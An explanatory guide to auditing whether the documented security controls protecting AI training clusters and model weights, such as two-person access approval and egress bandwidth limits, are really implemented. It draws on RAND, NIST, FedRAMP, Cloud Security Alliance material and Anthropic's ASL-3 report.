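# Auditing whether documented security controls for AI compute are actually implemented

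## What a security audit of AI compute examines

A security audit of AI compute uses evidence to check whether the protections around the machines that train and run AI models exist and work. AI compute means the chips, servers, networks and storage, and the buildings that house them. The developer is the company that trains a model, and the compute provider is the company that owns or operates the machines, though sometimes one firm is both. Developers and providers publish or file descriptions of their security, and the auditor checks how much of those descriptions is true of the actual machines.

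The files most worth protecting on those machines contain a trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights rank above other targets. Training a leading model was very expensive (RAND cited reports of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing time to run it. RAND put that running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words.

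### A training cluster, and one access to the weights

A training cluster is many servers connected tightly enough to work as one machine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides a cluster's computing environment into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Following an engineer who wants to resume training a model from last week's saved copy shows what each zone does.

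The engineer logs in from a laptop through the access zone, which checks the user's identity and permissions. Administrators log in the same way. The access zone also contains data transfer nodes, which are machines built to move very large datasets in and out of the site quickly.

Once inside, the engineer sends a request to the job scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that assigns the cluster's servers to jobs. The request specifies the code to run, the number of servers and the location of the files. The scheduler is in the management zone, along with the systems that handle identities, monitoring and configuration. It picks free servers and starts the job on them.

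Each of those servers holds several accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic. The job reads the weights from storage and loads them into the accelerators' memory. The accelerators then exchange partial results constantly, over one kind of link inside a rack and another between racks. Much of this traffic uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the other machine's operating system. Security software running in the operating system therefore monitors little of this traffic.

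As a training run proceeds, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model that it can restart from after a fault. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a long run depends on frequent checkpoints. Many sites keep their bulk data in object storage, which has only two basic operations, "put" to store a file and "get" to retrieve one. A single "get" on a checkpoint returns a complete copy of the model at that point in training.

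The baseboard management controller in every server offers a way in that bypasses all of these controls. It is a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server, change its boot settings or replace its firmware remotely. It runs independently of the server's operating system and connects over its own network. These controllers, the scheduler and the systems that manage the network fabric make up the management plane, meaning everything that administers the cluster.

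A thief must also get the weights off the site, which is harder because the files are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation. It lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as the possible ways out. The protection that size gives depends on the speed of the link. One terabyte takes 80 seconds to transfer at 100 gigabits per second and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, assuming the thief has the whole link. Size therefore helps the defender mostly where something limits the rate at which data can leave, and an auditor who is told that the weights are too big to steal should ask to see that limit.

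### Who could abuse each step

A theft can involve exactly the same steps as the engineer's legitimate job, differing only in who is using the account or why they are making the copy. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Step | Who could abuse it | What they could steal or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Login | An outside thief with a stolen password; an employee using their own account | Anything that account may read, possibly the weights |
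| Job scheduler | Staff who can submit jobs; a provider's administrator who can run jobs under other names | Weights, through a job that copies them; a training run, through a job that alters it |
| Servers | A technician with physical access; another customer on shared machines; a state agency that tampered with parts before delivery | Weights held in memory; the correctness of the training; the hardware itself |
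| Checkpoint storage | Anyone whose account can read or write there | A portable copy of the model; the run, if it resumes from a doctored checkpoint |
| Management plane | Provider administrators; any intruder who reaches the management network | Control over many servers at once, through firmware that survives a reinstallation |

Outside thieves have the widest choice of methods. RAND counted 38 ways to gain access to weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. One is to look for a less secure copy. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. None of the controls along the engineer's path protects such a copy, so auditors have to establish where all the copies are before they examine how well any one is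 guarded.

Specialists worry at least as much about staff. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and the danger from insiders was one of the points they came to agree on. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders. These programs act on their own inside the company's systems, with permissions like those of employees.

Provider staff are insiders whom the developer did not hire. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, lists what someone with physical access to an AI data centre could do, from stealing intellectual property to permanently destroying servers. It adds that no US federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with that access, because the government does not treat data centres as a critical infrastructure sector of their own. Federal systems on commercial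 clouds are subject to physical security requirements, but a developer that rents machines for private work depends on whatever vetting the provider chooses to do.

State agencies can do what other attackers do and more. IAPS lists three techniques it considers neglected: carrying weights out of the site, side-channel attacks and attacks on the hardware supply chain. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with cables, cooling units or chips before the operator installs them. The feasibility of such attacks is much less settled than the danger from criminals. RAND's experts largely agreed about what less capable attackers can do but disagreed about the most capable ones, particularly about their use of side channels. Auditors can therefore rely on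 fairly firm expert opinion when the threat is criminals or disgruntled employees, but they have to choose among contested estimates when it is a major intelligence service.

Besides weights, attackers can steal training methods and research findings, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers. Some of these can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and a cap on outgoing data does not prevent such leaks.

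### Controls, evidence and three questions

A control is a specific measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. For example, RAND recommends multiparty authorisation to protect against insiders, which could mean requiring a second person to approve each access to the weights. A policy is the written rule: "no one reads the production weights without a colleague's approval." The control is whatever enforces that rule, for instance a storage system that blocks the request until the second approval arrives. Evidence is anything that lets an outsider tell whether the control is real, such as an export of the storage system's settings, a year's access records matched against approvals, or the result of having someone try to read the weights alone.

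An audit compares such evidence with a stated requirement and reports where the two differ. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and treats requirements and verification as separate elements. It finds that regimes weak in either one achieve less compliance and leave more gaps in security. The distinction matters to auditors because they have nothing to compare the evidence with if nobody has written a requirement.

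The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes auditing guidelines for cloud providers that list each control alongside the steps an auditor should take. In one example, the auditor examines how a company determines its legal, contractual and technical obligations, then checks whether the company keeps and reviews a list of them and whether senior management exercises oversight.

Behind steps like these lie three separate questions, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

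An audit examines whether each control is well designed. Suppose administrators can restore a backup of the weights to another server without triggering the two-person rule. The rule's design is then flawed, even if everyone follows it. An auditor can often discover this from diagrams and interviews before testing anything.

The auditor checks whether each documented control exists. The policy may describe a system that the company has bought but not yet switched on, or has switched on for only one storage system out of four. To find out, the auditor has to look at the machines, or at records that come directly from them.

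*Has it worked over time?* A control can be present on the day of the audit but absent for much of the year. Suppose an engineer disabled the approval check during an outage in March and restored it in May. An auditor who inspects the check in June will find it running, and only the access records for March to May will show the gap. Auditors call this third property operating effectiveness. SOC 2 reports, a common kind of accountants' report on a service company's controls, come in two types that differ mainly in whether they cover it.

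The third question is the hardest to answer in a training cluster. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", while models, data and storage in an AI data centre change continually. They want automated logging at every point where a person or system accesses data, without slowing the computation. They acknowledge that building this is a significant engineering challenge, so an auditor should not assume that the records needed to answer the question for a whole year exist.

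### RAND's five security levels

How strong a control must be depends on which attackers it should stop. The common yardstick is a scale of five security levels from RAND's 2024 report. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs. SL2 should hold against most opportunistic attacks by professionals, SL3 against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 against most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 means protection from top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The levels are cumulative, and RAND lists measures for each, such as two-person approval at SL3 and hardware-enforced limits on the output rate at SL4.

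The scale has limits as an audit tool. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that judging which real systems meet a level is challenging and even controversial. It also confined the report to the theft of weights and excluded sabotage, so a site could do well on RAND's measures without an auditor learning much about whether someone had tampered with a checkpoint. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since begun to turn the top level into a standard that developers could build to, arguing that AI data centres need security standards specific to their use.

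### Where the general standards fit badly

Most audits of data centres today measure them against general standards, written for ordinary corporate and government computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which the think tank published in February, asks how well those standards suit a site that trains advanced models. The survey included:

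- three NIST documents on information security: the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, the large control catalogue SP 800-53, and SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information held by contractors
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security
- SOC 2
- the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices.

The Foundation restricted the analysis to the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one user, used only to train frontier models. The findings are easier to trust for that case as a result, but harder to apply to others. Many developers rent their machines, which splits responsibility for the controls between companies. The analysis also excludes the servers that answer customers' requests, which hold model weights too. The Foundation expects the difficulties to multiply when the analysis includes other owners,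 chips and uses.

Its main finding is that these standards were not written with AI training in mind. Internal traffic is the clearest example. Conventional network security guards the boundary between the site and the outside world, divides the interior into segments and inspects what passes between them. In a training cluster, the largest flows run between accelerators, over a fabric that has no points where traffic can be inspected or blocked. An auditor who asks for the firewall rules between segments may therefore get an accurate answer that doesn't apply to most of the traffic.

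According to the Foundation's analysis, a compromise of the management plane can cascade across the whole cluster because the same few systems control the firmware and scheduling of every server. The Foundation recommends that operators give the management network the strictest class of protection they have, isolate it, and monitor it where they can.

Operations teams treat checkpoints as backups, and the backup rules in general standards are mostly about whether the company can recover. But anyone who steals a checkpoint has the model. The Foundation judges that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoints or their integrity, and it recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

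Monitoring methods that work on an office network may be infeasible at the higher data rates of a training cluster. Isolating suspect servers after an alarm can halt a training run and waste expensive computing time. The Foundation also finds that the field lacks shared terms for events such as weight theft or the poisoning of a training run, so a company's incident plan may leave out the incidents that matter most.

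Many controls in the general standards still apply directly, and the Foundation recommends starting from NIST's set for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a supplement that adapts a general catalogue to one kind of system. NIST has already produced such an overlay for scientific supercomputers, which resemble training clusters. The finding is based on a survey of standards, so it doesn't show how many operators have voluntarily gone beyond them.

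Under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, the audited company describes the system that the auditor will examine. A provider's description might cover staff accounts, the customer portal and entry to the building, but omit checkpoint storage, the scheduler and the baseboard controllers. The auditor could test everything listed, find it sound, and have no particular reason under the standard to ask about the rest. The resulting report would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it as assurance about the model weights. A careful company will include checkpoints in the scope, but a general audit does not require this, so the scope statement is worth reading before the auditor's conclusion.

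A standard for AI data centres could close part of this gap, but none is established yet. IAPS called for one, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, is a step towards NIST guidelines. The draft is voluntary for private firms, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final text may end up in procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications did. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort, so an auditor who relied on it alone would not examine, for example, a technician who has a key to the server hall.

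## Sorting controls by whether they are documented and whether they are implemented

An auditor checks whether each control is documented and whether it is implemented. A control is documented if the company has written, in a policy, security plan, public framework or filing, that it is in place. It is implemented if it exists in the company's systems or in what staff actually do, whether or not anyone has described it. A company may document a control that nobody has switched on, or run one that nobody has written down. The two checks give four cases, and the company has to do something different about each.

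### Four cases from a training cluster

A control is both documented and implemented if, for example, a developer has written down the two-person rule for reading production weights and the storage system enforces it. Controls tend to be in this category when the engineers who run a system also supply its description. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies, advises providers to work this way and to draw their descriptions from configurations, tickets, monitoring and incident records. The auditor then has a stated rule to test against, though the control may still be too weak for the attacker in question.

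The security plan for the same cluster describes the management network as isolated from the office network. During installation, a technician connected the two with a cable to avoid driving to the site whenever a server needed a restart, and the cable is still there. The isolation is a paper-only control, meaning that it is documented but not implemented. This often happens because the people who write the plan are not the people who run the machines. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook*, a guide for cloud service providers, urges companies without a strong technical writer to hire one, and notes that many bring in outside advisers to help with the plan. A good writer makes the plan clearer but can only pass on what the engineers report. FedRAMP (2026) complained that people still write these plans by hand, in text with no direct link to the system, so a change such as the added cable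 does not update the plan.

A control that is documented but not implemented can leave a cluster less secure than an admitted gap would, because people base decisions on it. For example, managers who believe that the management network is isolated may put off patching the baseboard controllers connected to it. They would probably patch sooner if they knew the network was not isolated.

A storage engineer has written a script that alerts the on-call team whenever one account reads more than five checkpoints in an hour. The script works but isn't documented, which makes it an unwritten control. Such controls arise because engineers fix problems faster than they write them up, and because a company may prefer not to promise in writing something that an auditor could later find broken. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), a notice about changes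 to the programme's rules, describes a milder version, in which providers may do more than they document. Where the rules required an action at least every 30 days, providers made 30 days their goal, even if their commercial service might do it daily. FedRAMP reports that almost no provider tried to exceed the prescribed values in its security plan, but gives no count.

Undocumented controls are easily lost. Nobody is responsible for maintaining the storage engineer's script, so it may disappear when the team replaces the storage system, without anyone noticing that the alerts have stopped.

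Finally, nobody on this cluster checks whether someone has altered a checkpoint before a training run resumes from it, and no policy requires such a check. The control is neither documented nor implemented. This usually happens because nobody thought of the control or because the standard the company followed didn't require it. The Foundation for American Innovation found that general security standards treat checkpoints mainly as backups, so a company could follow them conscientiously and still have this gap. Nothing stops an attacker from tampering with a checkpoint, and the company has no record that would lead anyone to the problem.

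### Three comparisons

Whether an auditor finds each of these depends on where the auditor starts.

In the most familiar method, the auditor takes each written claim and looks for the setting, log or staff practice that would make it true. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors examine configuration records, pipeline controls and access policies to confirm that a developer has applied its security baseline, meaning the minimum protections for each type of model, in its deployed systems. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors must check that a cloud provider's actual measures match its documented ones, and they may not rely on documents or screenshots alone. On the cluster above, this comparison would confirm the two-person approval and expose the cable.

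An auditor can also work from the systems back to the documents, by exporting what is running, such as access rules, alert rules and scheduled scripts, and checking which document accounts for each item. This would reveal the checkpoint alert, as well as things that controls ought to cover but don't. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors obtain a complete inventory of the models a developer built or changed during the audit period, then compare it with training job logs and deployment pipelines. If the logs show a training run whose model is not in the inventory, that model's checkpoints may lie outside every control the company applies to its listed models.

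An auditor who checks the documents against the systems, or the systems against the documents, will not find a control that is missing from both, because neither offers a starting point. To identify what is missing, the auditor needs an outside list of the controls that ought to exist, taken from a published standard or from an analysis of how an attacker would proceed. The auditor then looks for each item in the documents and in the systems.

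| Where the auditor starts | What the auditor can find | What the auditor cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| The company's documents | Documented controls that are running; paper-only controls | Unwritten controls; missing controls |
| The systems | Documented controls that are running; unwritten controls | Paper-only controls; missing controls |
| An outside list of required controls | Missing controls, and the state of every other control on the list | Anything the list leaves out |

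An auditor who works only from the company's documents therefore misses two of the four cases. Even a perfect test of every claim in the security plan would not reveal the storage engineer's script or the missing check on checkpoints, because neither is documented.

The outside list has to be good. The Alliance's guidelines have auditors verify that a developer signs its weights and checkpoints and validates them before deployment, so an auditor who used the guidelines on this cluster would at least ask about altered checkpoints. But resuming a training run is not deployment, so a company could satisfy that item and still resume from an altered checkpoint. An auditor who traced the steps of an attack through the cluster would be more likely to notice this gap.

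An auditor who uses only the outside list will also not test any claims a developer makes beyond what the standards require, for instance in a public safety framework.

### An example with 50 controls

Suppose a standard requires 50 controls. A company has documented 40 of them, and 30 of those are running. Of the 10 it has not documented, 4 are running. Counting documented controls gives 40, counting running controls gives 34, and counting controls that are both documented and running gives 30.

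| | Running | Not running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not documented | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 50 |

Someone who only reads the documents finds 40 of the 50 required controls and reports 80%, while someone who tests for all 50 finds 34 running and reports 68%. The difference of six controls makes the documents look more reliable than they are. They are wrong about 14 controls, because they list 10 that are not running and omit 4 that are. The totals differ by only six because the 4 omissions offset 4 of the 10 false claims.

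An auditor who tests only the written claims would find that 30 of 40, or 75%, are true. This would catch all ten false claims, which is valuable to anyone who was relying on them. But the 75% is a share of the controls the company documented. The same 30 controls are 60% of those the standard requires, and that figure is too low because it omits four controls that are implemented but undocumented.

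The company could correct its documents without becoming safer. If it deleted the ten false claims and wrote up the four unwritten controls, the documents would list 34 controls, all of them running. Reading the documents and testing the controls would both give 68%, but 16 controls would still be missing. If it switched on the ten paper-only controls instead, the tested figure would rise to 88%, while the documents would still omit four working controls. The company can't tell from a percentage alone which of these to do, so the auditor should report the four counts as well.

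A percentage also treats all controls as equal. If one of the ten false claims is the two-person rule for reading weights, this company may be in more danger than one that scores 60% but has implemented that rule.

### Two documented controls at Anthropic

Real documents are seldom as easy to sort as these. One of the more detailed public examples is *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published in May 2025 when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. The report describes how the company implemented the third tier of security in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is meant to protect model weights from most attackers below the level of a targeted state operation. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, so an auditor today would have to ask for the current documents.

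One of the controls is two-party authorisation. According to Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An auditor can test each part of that description, for example by checking whether the system rejects a request made without the key, whether an approval given last week still grants access, and whether access ends when the permission expires.

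The other is a limit on outbound bandwidth, which the report calls an egress bandwidth control. It caps how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and wrote that it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult. The report doesn't give the rate. Keeping it from attackers may be sensible, but without it a reader cannot tell how strong the control was. A company could truthfully write that it restricts outbound bandwidth if its limit were 10 gigabits per second, which lets a terabyte out in about 13 minutes, or 10 megabits per second, at which the same terabyte takes about nine days.

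An outsider can classify both controls as documented, but cannot tell from the report alone whether they were also running, because the report is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic says that third-party audits of its initial design for these controls led to suggestions for improvement, but an audit of a design does not show that the design was built. The company also describes simulated attacks by outside specialists to confirm that its safeguards work, and the results of those attacks would be much better evidence.

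Anthropic added more than 100 new controls, but its public report described only a selection. A control missing from that report may well be in an internal security plan, so an auditor has to sort controls using the internal documents. Otherwise, a company that keeps details confidential would appear to have dozens of undocumented controls.

The report also shows why the list of required controls should come from someone other than the company being audited. Anthropic placed "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, outside the scope of this tier. A list of controls based on that analysis could omit protections against them. RAND's third security level is meant to stop insiders, among other attackers, so an auditor using RAND's list could reach a different conclusion about which controls were missing.

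### Controls that fit none of the four cases neatly

The most common difficulty is a control that the company has only partly deployed. Anthropic wrote that it was still working to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and most large organisations could say the same. How much an exception matters depends on what the control does. Blocking unapproved software on 90% of servers removes much of the risk, because an attacker may well land on a protected server. Requiring two-person approval on three of the four storage systems that hold the weights achieves far less, because a thief can steal the same weights from the fourth. For a control like this, the auditor should name the system that lacks it, because "75% deployed" is misleading.

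A related problem arises when a control runs at only one site. The plan might describe two-person approval as a company-wide rule when the developer has set it up in its own data centre but not in the one it rents. FedRAMP's *The Agency System Security Plan*, guidance for federal agencies that use cloud services, recommends that the description of each control include where it applies, who owns it, when it takes place and what evidence shows that it works. With those details, an auditor can record the control separately for each site. If 5 of the 34 running controls in the example above run at only one of two sites, an auditor who requires both sites reports 29 out of 50, or 58%, while one who accepts either site still reports 34, or 68%.

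Some documents describe planned controls in the present tense. "The system restricts outbound traffic" may describe a working limit, or one that the company intends to install next spring. Forms can encourage this even when nobody means to mislead. FedRAMP's template for low-impact systems stated that its tables describe controls "as they are implemented", so a writer who fills it in before the engineers have finished will tend to write as though they had. Anthropic avoided this problem when describing its bandwidth limits by separating what it had done from what it expected to do. An auditor who suspects that a sentence is premature can ask when the control first acted, and for a record from that day. Until the company can produce that record, the control is paper-only, however firm the plans for it are.

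Substitute controls take more judgment to assess. Suppose the standard requires inspection of traffic between segments of the internal network, but the fabric linking the accelerators does not allow it. The operator instead restricts who may submit jobs and limits what can leave the cluster. The auditor has to judge whether these measures serve the purpose of the original control. They might be enough if the purpose was to stop stolen weights from leaving, but they do very little to detect one compromised server attacking another. Even if the substitute is excellent, a plan that still describes internal inspection contains a false claim, and the operator should rewrite it to describe the measures it actually uses.

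A control can also be running but useless, like the 10-gigabit limit or a second approver who accepts every request within seconds. Such controls differ from absent ones because they need a fix, such as a lower limit or a more careful approver, rather than installation. FedRAMP requires assessors to check that measures match their documentation and, under a separate rule, that they have the intended outcome. The two-by-two table doesn't show whether controls work, so an auditor should add a note on effectiveness beside each control counted as running.

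### The status labels in US federal security plans

FedRAMP has labels for several of these cases. Its Rev5 certification path takes its controls from revision 5 of NIST SP 800-53, and providers use five labels to report the implementation status of each control. These rules apply to cloud services that seek federal customers, so they do not bind a developer that trains models on its own machines, but an auditor could use the same labels for any training cluster.

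| Label | What the provider claims | What remains for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | The whole control is running | Test it, since it could still be a paper-only control |
| Partially Implemented | Some of the control is running | Find out which parts, machines or sites lack it |
| Planned | The control is not running yet | Count it as absent and check the completion date |
| Alternative Implementation | A substitute does the job | Test the substitute against the original purpose |
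| Not Applicable | The system does not need the control | Examine the reason |

Under the older templates, a provider could select more than one label for a control. The *Playbook* gives the example of a control that requires a system to display a notice before granting access and to keep it on screen until the user accepts it. A provider that has implemented the first part and is still working on the second selects both "Implemented" and "Planned". The assessor then grades the control "Other than Satisfied", as for any control with a planned or partly implemented portion, so the provider's partial progress appears in the labels but not in the grade.

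"Not Applicable" is the label most open to misunderstanding. Continuum GRC's *Understanding Implementation Status*, a compliance vendor's guide, reserves it for rare cases in which a technical limitation prevents the control. FedRAMP asks providers to give a rationale for the label. Many providers apply it to a control on temporary and emergency accounts because they have no such accounts, but FedRAMP still considers the control applicable. The provider has to cite the policy that prohibits those accounts and describe any technical measures that prevent or detect them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that claims never to keep weights on laptops still needs a rule against it and a way to detect violations.

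The provider assigns the labels in the document itself, so no label exists for an unwritten control. Missing controls are easier to catch, because the provider must fill in an entry for every control in FedRAMP's baseline, the required set for its level of risk. The form therefore prompts the provider to consider baseline controls it has never thought about, but not protections that the baseline omits.

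FedRAMP is replacing the security plan with a new record. Under its *Security Decision Record* (2026), new Rev5 applicants must supply the record from January 2027, and existing holders from August 2027, with a grace period until their next assessment. The record keeps the five labels, but the provider now picks only one for each control, so the half-finished notice would presumably be labelled "Partially Implemented", with the detail moved into the text. The record also contains more evidence than the plan. The provider describes how it checks that each measure is appropriate and works as intended, and the same entry includes the results of an independent assessor's checks, so a reader can see whether the assessor disagrees with an "Implemented" label.

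The labels may not last long, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. Under Rev5's successor, 20x, providers must explain the measures behind each of a set of security indicators, or why they have none. Services in one of its higher classes must also supply daily measurements for up to the past year, where they have them. A provider would find it harder to keep a paper-only control going for long under this rule, because it would have no daily measurements of that control to supply.

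FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) now also classes an out-of-date control statement as a vulnerability, which the provider must find and fix like any other. On the training cluster, the sentence about the isolated management network would have become a vulnerability when the technician plugged in the cable. The document recommends that providers check the parts of a system that are likely to drift from their intended state, at intervals from seven days to three months depending on the class of certification.

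### Whether an undocumented control deserves credit

Auditors have to decide how to treat the four undocumented controls in the example that are running. The case for counting them is that a control protects against theft equally well whether or not it is documented. An auditor who ignores the storage engineer's alert, which protects the checkpoints, understates the company's protection and might recommend buying something the company already has. Strictly requiring documentation also rewards the wrong work, since a company can raise its score just by writing documents and lower it by building a control before the documents are ready.

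For some controls in low-impact software services, FedRAMP has let providers attest that a control exists, with no documentation or independent assessment. This concession accepts an untested statement for services where a failure would do limited harm. It is unsuitable for protecting model weights, where an auditor would want to see the control work whether or not a document describes it.

There are good reasons not to give credit for a control that is implemented but undocumented. Without a written rule, the auditor can't say what would count as a failure. If the script sends no alert when an account reads six checkpoints over two hours, the auditor can't tell whether it is broken or working as its author intended. A company also can't review a control or train staff on it if only one engineer knows about it. The Cloud Security Alliance requires companies to "establish, document, approve,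 communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" application security policies, so an unwritten policy falls short even if everyone follows it. And if auditors gave full credit for unwritten controls, companies would have less reason to write them down.

The objections raise valid concerns about whether the control will still be there next year and whether anyone could tell if it failed, but neither is a reason to deny that it is protecting the checkpoints today. It makes sense to count a tested but undocumented control as present protection and report the missing documentation as a separate finding. The auditor can ask the storage engineer to write down what the script should do, get a manager to take responsibility for it, and test it against that description. Past protection is harder to credit. If the alert records go back only to April, the auditor has no basis for crediting the script before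 then, even if the engineer remembers installing it in January.

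## Collecting evidence that a control is running

To count a control as running, an auditor needs evidence from the systems or the people who operate them, whether or not the company has documented the control. Two-person approval for access to checkpoints, for example, depends on both. The storage system has to refuse a request from one person acting alone, and the colleague who approves requests has to read them first.

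The usual American method comes from SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), a guide to assessing the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It offers three methods: examine, interview and test. NIST has also adapted the guide for companies that hold sensitive federal information. The draft of that version, *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), uses two-person approval, which it calls dual authorization, as its worked example. NIST published the final version in May 2026 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026).

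The draft divides the control into two statements for the auditor to confirm. One is that the company has defined which commands or other actions need two people. The other is that the system enforces the two-person rule for those actions.

Both statements depend on a list that the company writes. A company that listed only the deletion of checkpoints could meet both while letting any engineer copy checkpoints without anyone else's approval. The auditor therefore has to judge the list before testing anything against it. To protect model weights, the list should include every action that produces a copy, such as reading a checkpoint, restoring a backup or mounting the storage on another server. It should also include changing the approval rule.

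### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST uses "examine" to mean read, inspect or analyse. For two-person approval, Ross and Pillitteri suggest examining the access policy, design documents, system settings, the list of actions that need two people and the list of users' approved privileges. An auditor might learn from the settings that the rule applies to three storage systems but not to the one that holds backups, or that a group of administrators is exempt. Finding such flaws by examination takes little effort, but examination can't show that the software does what its settings specify, or that no other program reaches the same files by a route the settings don't cover.

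The draft suggests interviewing administrators and the staff responsible for enforcing access. A useful question is what they do when the rule gets in their way, such as who gives the second approval if storage fails at three in the morning and the training run stops. The on-call engineer may answer that the team has an emergency account that skips this approval. The auditor can then look for that account and the records of its use, even if no document mentions it. Interviews help the auditor find where to look, but they are poor proof that the system enforces anything, because staff describe how they believe the system works and, after a briefing from the compliance department, may describe how it ought to work.

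To test a control is to exercise it under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen. The auditor can ask for an ordinary user account and a dummy checkpoint filled with random numbers, so that the test exposes no real weights, and then try to:

- read the file alone, which the system should refuse
- read it with a colleague's approval, which should work (if it doesn't, the earlier refusal may only mean that the account is broken)
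- approve the request from a second account belonging to the same person
- reuse an approval that has expired or that was for a different file
- read the file through a job submitted to the scheduler, which may run with wider permissions than the user has
- restore a backup of the file to another server.

These attempts give the best available evidence of what the system does along those six routes on the day of the test. They don't show what it did on earlier dates, what it does along routes the auditor didn't think of, or whether two colleagues would collude. NIST's text for the control, as reproduced on myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, advises organisations to consider rotating the approval duty to reduce the risk of collusion. An auditor can check for rotation by counting how often the same two names appear together in the approval records.

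### How the auditor reaches a finding

The auditor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied." *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) defines "satisfied" as a fully acceptable result. "Other than satisfied" indicates a potential anomaly, but it may also mean that the auditor could not get enough information to decide.

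Suppose the company's list of actions is sound, so the auditor marks the first statement "satisfied". Three storage systems then reject a request from one person acting alone, but the backup system grants it. The auditor marks enforcement "other than satisfied", even though most of it works. The finding would be the same if the provider had refused to allow any test of the backup system during a training run, even though that system might be secure. This rule gives the provider a reason to cooperate, but the label alone doesn't show whether the control failed or couldn't be tested, so the auditor should record which.

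A finding of "satisfied" needs a similar explanation. NIST's procedures list documents, people and mechanisms that auditors can choose from, and NIST sets no expected number of methods. One auditor could reach "satisfied" after reading the policy and talking to an administrator, and another only after all six attempts had gone as they should. NIST describes effort by depth (how rigorous the work was) and coverage (how much the auditor looked at). NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older revision of the guide, defines a basic reading as a high-level check for required content and obvious errors, and a comprehensive reading as a thorough analysis of whether the document is correct and complete.

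Published audit steps vary in the same way. In its guidelines for cloud providers, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors examine the application security policy and the evidence of its annual review. An auditor could complete this check properly without looking at any running system. For the software development process, auditors also interview staff, analyse tickets and inspect samples such as scan reports and patch records.

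The 2014 edition of SP 800-53A, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, warns against assessments that amount to "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". It defines an effective control as one that is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. Documents alone are weak evidence of any of these.

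### Ranking evidence by who produced it

Evidence is more reliable when the company under audit has had fewer chances to select or alter it. The table ranks five kinds of evidence about the two-person rule, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Who produced it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The company's writers | Nobody may have switched the rule on |
| Screenshot of a settings page | Provider staff | It covers one system at one moment, possibly a test system, and is easy to edit |
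| Export of settings or access records | Provider staff, from the system | Whoever wrote the query may have left out systems, accounts or dates |
| Query run while the auditor watches | Provider staff, on the auditor's instructions | The account running it may not have permission to see everything |
| Test by the auditor | The auditor | It covers only the day and the routes tested |

NIST makes a similar distinction. To "observe" a mechanism, the auditor has to watch or look at it directly rather than read what someone else has written about it. FedRAMP follows the same reasoning and bans relying on documents or screenshots alone.

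Getting stronger evidence often takes little effort. The auditor can name a server and ask an engineer to open its settings page during a video call instead of accepting a screenshot. Before the engineer runs a query, the auditor can read it and check that the engineer is connected to the production system rather than a copy.

The auditor's own test is stronger evidence than a provider's export of access records, but it covers one afternoon, while the export may cover a year. To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor needs the export and has to find ways to make it more trustworthy.

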